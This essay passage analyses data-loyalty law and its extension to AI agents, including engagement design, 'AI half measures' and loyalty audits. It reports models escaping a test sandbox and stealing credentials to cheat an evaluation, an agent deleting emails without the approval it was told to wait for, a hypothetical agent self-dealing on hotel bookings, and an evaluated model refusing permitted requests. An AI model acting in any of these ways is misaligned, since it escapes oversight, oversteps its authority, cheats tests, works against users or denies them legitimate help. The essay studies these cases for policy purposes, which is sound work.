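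The federal rule does not bind state courts, so a state statute like the 2023 model is a safer route for private lawsuits. The model would also let plaintiffs claim restitution, which would require the company to give up what it gained from the betrayal. Richards and colleagues argue that compensation alone would bring back the need to prove harm. The sleep company's profits from its late-night offers would be easier to calculate than the value of its users' lost trust.

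### Vagueness

Hartzog and Richards (2022) report in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* that critics most often call the duty of loyalty vague. Hartzog and Richards reply that a flexible standard can adapt to new technology, as negligence law adapted to the car. Courts would clarify the duty case by case, and companies unsure of its limits would probably avoid conduct that might breach it. The model statute makes the duty somewhat more precise by judging a practice from the standpoint of a reasonable trusting party, so a company doesn't have to find out each user's personal interests.

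This answer is good for practices that the specific duties cover but less convincing for the general duty, because there is no obvious way to compare a network's advertising revenue with the time its users waste. Negligence became clearer because courts heard a great many cases. Companies can keep loyalty cases out of court by requiring customers to use private arbitration. The model statute would make such clauses unenforceable when companies impose them before a dispute arises. Without that provision, courts would struggle to clarify the duty. Uncertainty may also deter companies from offering useful services as well as harmful ones.

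### Individualism

Some critics say that a duty owed to individual users cannot deal with harms to society. Richards and Hartzog share the concern. The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* summarizes their view that individual decisions about privacy policies cannot account for damage to civil rights or democratic self-government. They therefore want companies to serve the collective interests of people who share the same vulnerabilities. The model statute's test includes collective risks such as the corrosion of public debate.

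If users' interests conflict, the company should give priority to the most vulnerable group. The authors put this rule in proposed legislative findings rather than the statute's text. It partly answers the question that Martin's fraud example raised about whose interests come first. The rule would help if a fraud detector wrongly flagged members of one ethnic group more often than others, but it would not settle an ordinary conflict between one innocent suspect and thousands of other cardholders.

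The collective approach largely answers the objection, but the general duty still does not cover people who do not use a service, even if the service damages their elections. The collective approach also weakens the argument about the right to sue, because damage to public debate looks much less like the personal betrayals that courts have traditionally recognized than a trustee's theft does.

### Khan and Pozen's critique

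Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen of Columbia Law School argue that the proposal does too little about the companies' market power and their reliance on surveillance. They fear that it would encourage complacency and lead lawmakers to abandon stronger regulation, while companies that gave up a few flagrant abuses could call themselves trustworthy and continue with the same business.

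Facebook's reaction gave them some reason to worry. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appeared to endorse the idea in an interview, according to the Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*.

Part of this criticism applies to Richards and Hartzog's earlier work. In 2017 they suggested that Congress might adopt a plan by Balkin and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, under which companies could volunteer to become information fiduciaries in return for immunity from uncertain liability. A company could use this bargain to protect its existing business. The 2022 version is less open to this objection, because powerful companies would have to accept the duty and could not ask users to waive it.

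Khan and Pozen's point about market power applies to both versions. A duty of loyalty does not by itself reduce a company's market power, even if the duty grows with that power. Richards and Hartzog agree that even loyal companies might need to be broken up, and say that lawmakers can pursue privacy and competition reforms together. Nothing in the law prevents this, but it is less clear whether Congress would have the political energy for both, and Richards and Hartzog concede that it might not.

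Khan and Pozen also see a conflict with corporate law. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must pursue the interests of stockholders. If exploiting users is profitable, directors might seem to have a duty to stockholders to do it and a duty to users not to.

Richards and Hartzog would put users first. They compare the duty of loyalty to the minimum wage, which also reduces profits but does not stop directors from serving stockholders within the law. A federal duty would override any conflicting state law, which answers most of the legal objection. Khan and Pozen had also complained that advocates of information fiduciaries tended to limit users' rights to avoid threatening a company's value, but Richards and Hartzog offer companies no such protection. Directors who answer to stockholders will still want to read the duty as narrowly as they can, so its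 effect depends heavily on enforcement.

Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* that Delaware directors already owe a kind of data loyalty to the corporation itself, because companies now depend on personal data and directors must guard against the legal risks of misusing it. This duty could restrain a company that expects lawsuits or new legislation. It helps users much less when their exploitation is lawful and likely to remain so, because directors owe the duty to the company.

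### The end of targeted advertising

Companies defend targeted advertising by saying that people prefer relevant advertisements. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* distinguishes advertisements relevant to the user's interests from those relevant to what an advertiser hopes to sell. Richards and Hartzog would allow targeting of the first kind if it were transparent. They say the current practice could not continue, and if that means the end of markets in which platforms serve both users and advertisers, "so be it".

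The 2023 model is more specific and would ban all "cross-context behavioral advertising", which uses a person's activity on one company's site or app to target them on another's. The sleep app could no longer target someone with sedative ads based on their having looked up insomnia elsewhere. It could still advertise a mattress beside an article about mattresses, because that requires no profile of the reader.

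Richards and Hartzog largely accept this objection and argue that the result would be worth it. They make a good case against manipulative targeting, but they do not estimate how much revenue free services would lose or who would pay for them instead. Someone who cannot afford a subscription might reasonably prefer a free service with targeted advertisements. The model statute would not let that person choose cross-context targeting, however well they understood it.

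### Loyalty in legislation

Several bills have used the word "loyalty" for quite different obligations.

| Bill | What its loyalty provision required |
|---|---|
| Data Care Act (US Senate, 2019) | No use of identifying data that benefits the provider to the user's detriment and either causes foreseeable, material physical or financial harm or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user |
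| Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act (US Senate, 2019) | No deceptive or harmful data practices, and no processing or transfer of data in violation of the act |
| New York Privacy Act (state bill, 2019) | A fiduciary's care, loyalty and confidentiality in securing data against privacy risks, and action in the consumer's best interests without regard to the company's own |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (US House, 2022) | Strict limits on data collection and related protections under the title "Duty of Loyalty", but no general duty |

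The sleep company might escape the Data Care Act by arguing that a subscription is not a material financial harm and that users who have read about the offers should expect them. The New York bill would make escape much harder because the company could not consider its own profits at all. That rule is stricter than the 2023 model, which lets companies pursue their own interests until those interests conflict with users'.

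The American Data Privacy and Protection Act cleared committee with bipartisan support. Hartzog and Richards wrote at the time that lawmakers were "a stone's throw away" from realizing the potential of data loyalty, according to IAPP's *Full potential for data loyalty in US 'a stone's throw away'*. Congress did not pass the bill and still has not enacted a general privacy statute, so there is no general federal duty of data loyalty.

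States have tended to give consumers a list of rights and businesses a list of obligations, according to Wilson and Reid's *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries*. The New York Privacy Act was before the state legislature again in 2023. Serwin and colleagues wrote after more than a dozen states had passed broad privacy laws, but they still treat a duty of loyalty to users as a proposal. They recommend the corporate duty partly because it already exists.

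Richards and colleagues point to 2021 guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, under which organizations should put children's best interests first when they process children's data. The guidance does not extend the same principle to adults.

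## From digital platforms to AI systems

A duty of loyalty would stop a social network from showing people photographs of their former partners to keep them scrolling. *Against Engagement* (Richards and Hartzog, 2024) examines the business model that makes such tactics profitable.

Engagement is a measure of the time, attention and interaction that people give a service. For a service that sells advertising, more engagement means more advertisements watched and more revenue. Richards and Hartzog object less to the measurement than to the belief that more engagement is always better because it reveals what people want. A manager who believes this can dismiss the question of whether the product is good for anyone as paternalism. But companies work to produce the choices they then cite as evidence of people's preferences. They test rival designs on users, remove stopping points with endless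 scrolling and send notifications to bring people back. When Facebook added five reactions, such as "Love" and "Angry", to its "Like" button, it gave users more ways to respond and gained a more detailed record of their feelings.

Richards and Hartzog blame engagement models for surveillance, lost concentration, damage to mental health and relationships, and public debate that rewards outrage. Their evidence is uneven. In a Carnegie Mellon study, students who took a test with their phones on and able to receive messages did 20% worse on average than students whose phones were off. This is good evidence about interruptions, but interruptions can also come from a friend's text rather than a platform built to maximize engagement. Richards and Hartzog acknowledge that the research on mental health is contested. They quote a National Academies review that did not find support for the claim that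 social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, although it identified risks such as lost sleep and unhealthy comparisons with others.

Richards and Hartzog propose a new legal wrong, "wrongful engagement". A company would commit it by unfairly, deceptively or abusively using personal data or product design to influence how much people take part in an online service. Taking part includes how long people stay, how often they return and how much they reveal about themselves. Both open and hidden influence could qualify, but an absorbing film or a language course that keeps students practising normally would not.

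Existing consumer law addresses some of these practices. The FTC acted against Epic Games over screens in Fortnite that led young people to buy things by accident. But an endless feed may contain no misrepresentation, and its operator can argue that the benefits of a free service outweigh any injury. Richards and Hartzog therefore look to duties of loyalty and to laws against "abusive" practices, which interfere with people's ability to make rational decisions. They also suggest borrowing from gambling law and restricting the surveillance advertising that pays for engagement. The loyalty and abusiveness rules matter most, because the "unfair" and "deceptive" standards come from the consumer law that Richards and Hartzog find inadequate.

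The test could also apply to AI products. If a company found that lonely people typed for longer when its chatbot ended each answer with a teasing question, then made that the chatbot's standard behavior, it would be using design to increase participation, as social networks do.

### Four half measures

Richards and Hartzog were already applying their theory to AI by then. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on AI accountability. Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023) replied on 12 June with *Comments of the Cordell Institute on AI Accountability*. They argued that rules built around transparency and bias mitigation were "AI half-measures", which look like governance but fail to hold anyone liable for harm when lawmakers use them alone. On 12 September, Hartzog (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in *Prepared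 Testimony and Statement for the Record* that ethical principles and individual control were half measures too.

The *Florida Law Review* published the full argument, *Against AI Half Measures*, in January 2026. In it, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues define a half measure as a policy too weak for the risks that AI systems pose to individuals and society. They consider most half measures worth having, but fear that lawmakers will adopt them and think they have done enough.

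Suppose an employer uses an AI system to score the facial expressions of job applicants in video interviews. One applicant looks nervous, gets a low score and is rejected.

Transparency would tell the applicant that the system exists and perhaps how it works. Hartzog and colleagues agree that people have a right to know the basis of such decisions, but knowing about a score does not change it. They draw on ten limits of transparency that Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford identified. Disclosure achieves little, for example, if the people in charge have nothing to fear from exposure. It also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, and even a system's creators may be unable to explain its results. A good transparency rule would therefore have to give people a way to act on what they learn. The applicant could use an explanation of the score in an appeal, but only if the law allowed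 appeals.

Technical improvements might remove a bias in the scores against some ethnic groups, but fairness has several competing mathematical definitions, and companies may choose whichever suits them. Hartzog and colleagues also think accuracy can make AI more dangerous, because a system that reads every face equally well is more attractive to anyone who wants to judge people by their faces. They make a similar point about privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organizations use data while revealing less about individuals. The applicant would still not get the job if the system analysed the video on the applicant's own laptop and kept the recording private.

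The system's maker might also have published ethical principles. A Harvard study of 36 sets of AI principles found eight common themes, including privacy, accountability and fairness. Hartzog and colleagues complain that companies readily promise to avoid practices outside their business model but say nothing about the dubious practices that make them money. Ethics boards often have no power to stop a product. Hartzog and colleagues call transparency and technical improvements "foundational and stackable", meaning that lawmakers can build on them, but consider self-imposed standards ineffective.

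Individual control would let the applicant refuse the interview, but refusing would probably lose them the job. This is the familiar problem with notice and choice. Hartzog and colleagues add that millions of separate choices, even well-informed ones, may not produce what is best for society. They also doubt the value of giving people ownership of their data or of what an AI system makes from it, because ownership helps only when someone can identify the misuse and transferring property would remedy it.

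Few people would defend any of these measures as sufficient alone, and Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that several bills combine them with stronger duties. Their warning therefore depends on whether lawmakers adopt only these measures. Colorado did something close to that. Its 2024 AI Act resembled a Connecticut bill that imposed a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the act took effect, Colorado replaced it with a new law. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes the new law as narrowing companies' obligations to transparency and limiting consumers' rights. This supports the warning, but it also suggests that stronger rules are hard to keep.

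### Neutrality and inevitability

Hartzog and colleagues think lawmakers settle for half measures partly because lawmakers see technology as neutral and its spread as inevitable. If AI were neutral, the law would need to regulate only how people use it, but every design makes some things easier. Facial recognition makes it easier to watch people, which gives power to whoever is watching. Hartzog and colleagues therefore want the law to hold developers responsible for their designs as well.

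Hartzog and colleagues respond to claims that AI is inevitable by pointing out that people build these systems and can also prohibit or reshape them. They argue that lawmakers should ask whether a system ought to exist before writing rules for it. They call this the "micro existential question" and consider the "macro" question, whether superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, a distraction. Regulating a system can confer legitimacy on it. When Maryland regulated police use of facial recognition, for example, it made that use more legitimate, however good the safeguards were.

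That dismissal is much less convincing now. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a closed test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. The incident was far less serious than extinction, but it also differs from the abuses that Hartzog and colleagues have in mind, in which a company or government uses AI against people, because the models acted outside the limits their developer had set.

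### Duties, design rules and bans

Hartzog and colleagues propose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that users cannot waive and that become stricter the more vulnerable people are. The maker of a chatbot that people consult about suicidal thoughts would owe its users more than the maker of a spelling checker would. Hartzog and colleagues recommend taking the wording of the duty of loyalty from a 2023 Senate bill, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. The bill's duty resembles Richards and Hartzog's own prohibition but applies only to substantial conflicts with a person's best interests.

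The duty of care covers harm that nobody profits from. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that an AI agent had deleted emails from the researcher's inbox, although it had been told to recommend deletions and wait for approval. A rule against self-dealing would not apply, but the developer might have failed to take reasonable care. The same could be true of the OpenAI break-in.

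The authors' main example of a duty of care is the Connecticut bill, which passed the state senate in 2024 but failed under threat of a veto. Companies using AI for consequential decisions would have had to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. If they met the bill's other requirements, such as impact assessments and an annual review, courts would have presumed they had taken reasonable care. Companies could therefore have satisfied much of a substantive duty through the kind of paperwork that Hartzog and colleagues distrust.

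Richards and Hartzog would supplement the general duties with more specific rules. Companies would have to test AI systems before release and would be liable for foreseeable harm, including some harm that other people cause with those systems. Executives could be personally responsible. The FTC has already taken a similar step in a data security case against Drizly, an online alcohol marketplace, where it imposed continuing obligations on the chief executive. Richards and Hartzog also suggest licensing, which would require a company to justify a system before selling it.

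For some uses they want outright bans:

- emotion recognition
- unconstrained facial recognition
- remote biometric identification in social spaces
- predictive policing
- social scoring
- fully automated hiring and firing

The first ban would end the scoring of applicants' expressions, whereas an audit might only make the scoring more accurate. But the article gives little argument for each ban, and some need more than others. Objecting to the purpose of social scoring is easier than objecting to every form of automated hiring, since human interviewers can be biased too.

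Hartzog and colleagues would let individuals sue and give regulators more money and staff. They want both because public agencies can win large penalties that few individuals could. In April 2024, for instance, the Federal Communications Commission fined wireless carriers nearly $200 million for sharing customers' locations without consent.

### A travel agent on commission

An AI agent can answer questions and also carry out tasks for its user, such as booking a trip. Suppose a user asks an agent to book three nights near a conference for at most $250 a night. Hotel A costs $240 a night and pays the agent's operator a 10% commission. Hotel B costs $190 a night, has better reviews and pays no commission. The agent books Hotel A. The user spends an extra $150 so that the operator can earn $72.

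The agent has leaked no data and has stayed within the user's budget. The terms of service may even disclose that the operator earns commissions. This is still a clear case of self-dealing, because the operator gains by giving the user a worse and more expensive room.

If Hotel A were the better choice, the operator could book it and keep the $72 commission without working against the user, so Richards and Hartzog's model statute would probably allow the commission. A traditional fiduciary could not take an undisclosed commission even then. The case is harder if the two hotels are equally good and the agent always picks the one that pays. No single user loses anything, but hotels may raise their prices to cover the commissions, and all users would then pay more.

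Genasci Smith and colleagues use a similar hotel example in their brief, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published in August 2026. They would impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, rather than on the agents themselves, because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and they could not steer users towards partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. They would need informed consent to use data for anything beyond the user's instructions, and affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions.

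The brief does not name Richards or Hartzog, and it bases its duty on the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf. It uses agency law as a model for legislation, arguing that courts are unlikely to apply it to AI companies unprompted. Like Richards and Hartzog, it raises doubts about disclosure, because a user who sees only Hotel A cannot tell what the agent passed over. But it relies more on consent than they do. With people's consent, an operator could train its models on their travel records. Under Richards and Hartzog's model statute, consent would not excuse a disloyal use.

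The brief's duty is also narrower. It applies only when an agent acts with a user's delegated authority, and it would start in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance, so the hotel booking would probably fall outside its first stage. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026, could cover the booking sooner because it would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers to the user's detriment.

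Any of these proposals would be hard to enforce. The user may never learn about Hotel B, and few people would sue over $150. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore think private lawsuits would not be enough, and would also require companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. In the hotel example, the FTC would be relying on the operator to report its own disloyalty.

### The case for contracts and audits

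Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, advocates tools that Hartzog and colleagues consider insufficient. The provider of an AI agent would voluntarily promise specific duties in its contract with users, publish tests of whether the agent fulfils them and let outsiders audit the results. Greenwood argues that companies could do this now, without waiting for courts or legislators to decide whether AI companies are fiduciaries. Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned the report, which is based on contract and agency law and cites neither Richards nor Hartzog.

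Greenwood points to legal software as evidence that a market can produce such promises. Its providers often agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent, because lawyers might otherwise lose the legal privilege that protects their clients' communications. But law firms are demanding customers with professional duties. Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the providers accepted duties of loyalty. The terms generally made users bear the risk of relying on the product.

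Existing law also provides a minimum. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which many states have adopted in some form, a person who makes a mistake in an automated transaction may be able to cancel the transaction if the system gave them no chance to confirm it or correct the mistake. Greenwood thinks providers generally cannot contract out of this rule. The rule would help a user who entered the wrong dates, but the travel agent could comply by asking "Book Hotel A for $720?" without mentioning Hotel B. FTC endorsement guidelines might require the operator to disclose its commission, though Genasci Smith and colleagues say it is unclear how regulators will apply them to agents.

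Greenwood's test shows what an audit of loyalty might look like. It gives a language model a set of contractual duties and a file of the user's preferences and spending limits, then presents 40 consumer and 7 business scenarios. Seven rule-based scorers check for specific behaviours, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase. Another language model judges whether the whole response matches what a loyal agent should do.

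In the April 2026 run, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, passed the final judgement in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. It also passed the confirmation check in every scenario, though some involved no purchase to confirm. In all seven failures, it refused a request it should have carried out. For example, it would not estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic because it interpreted its limits on purchases as ruling out giving information. Richards and Hartzog's prohibition on betrayal would not cover this kind of failure, since an agent can be useless without being disloyal, but Greenwood's contract does because it includes a duty to act.

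The results provide much less evidence about conflicts of interest, which the scorers tested in only three scenarios. The model passed all three, but in one, a search for a television, it did not explicitly disclose any commercial ties. In another scenario, which closely resembled the hotel booking, the user wanted project management software and a loyal agent should have disclosed a referral commission. The model refused to help, and the conflict scorer marked the scenario as not applicable because its data contained no signal of a conflict.

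A more basic difficulty is that Greenwood's test instructs the model to be loyal and checks whether it complies, whereas the travel agent's operator might instruct it to favour Hotel A. An auditor would need to examine the system the company runs and its commission agreements, and compare the system's bookings with the rooms it rejected. Greenwood's software could process records from working agents, but this study did not test any such agents. It also used single exchanges, so it cannot show whether an agent would stay loyal through a long negotiation. Audits of this kind would be useful for enforcing a duty of loyalty, but if a company had never promised loyalty, an auditor would have no standard to hold it to.

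### People outside the relationship

Someone wrote a public blog about their illness in 2012, and an AI developer later scraped it to train a chatbot. The blogger has never used the chatbot or heard of the developer. Genasci Smith and colleagues' duty does not protect the blogger, who has delegated nothing to an agent. Richards and Hartzog's usual argument does not fit well either, because the blogger never chose to trust the developer. Hartzog and colleagues say that duties within relationships have two advantages: people enter the relationships voluntarily, and the duties fit better with free expression. Neither advantage carries over easily to duties imposed on a stranger who reads or copies a public page.

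The bill they recommend might nevertheless cover the blogger. One part of its duty protects people's experience on a company's platform, but another protects "the personal data of the person" without requiring that person to be a user. If the developer came under the bill, a court could read this as a duty to everyone in the training data. The court would then have to decide what was in the best interests of millions of strangers, with no service or shared purpose to guide it.

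Other rules in the article suit this case better because they would limit the developer's power over the blogger without assuming a relationship of trust between them. Lawmakers could restrict the collection of personal data, or require developers to justify their data before they sell a system. A duty of care could apply if the chatbot began telling people about the blogger's illness. Hartzog and colleagues would also make companies protect the data they hold against scraping, which would help a private patient forum more than a blog that its author wanted everyone to read.

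A loyal agent can also harm people outside the relationship. In one of Greenwood's scenarios, a user asks for a credit report on John Doe to give to a bank. The model refuses on privacy grounds, and the judge marks the refusal as a failure because the agent should have prepared the report carefully, knowing that the bank would rely on it. The judge's assessment covers the user and the bank but not whether Doe agreed. If the user is not Doe and doesn't have his permission, the refusal seems right.

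Richards and Hartzog's rule of putting the most vulnerable group first applies to conflicts among the people a company serves, so it does not protect Doe. But their proposed duty not to betray the user allows the agent to refuse, just as a lawyer's loyalty to a client does not extend to helping with fraud. A duty of care, or ordinary privacy law, could require the agent to refuse.

The law gives less guidance when the user's request is legal. The travel agent might reserve refundable rooms at five hotels and cancel four on the last permitted day. This would serve its user well but leave hotels with empty rooms and other travellers with fewer to choose from, especially if a million agents did the same. Hartzog and colleagues want the law to consider such collective harms, but they do not say whether care for outsiders should override loyalty to the user.
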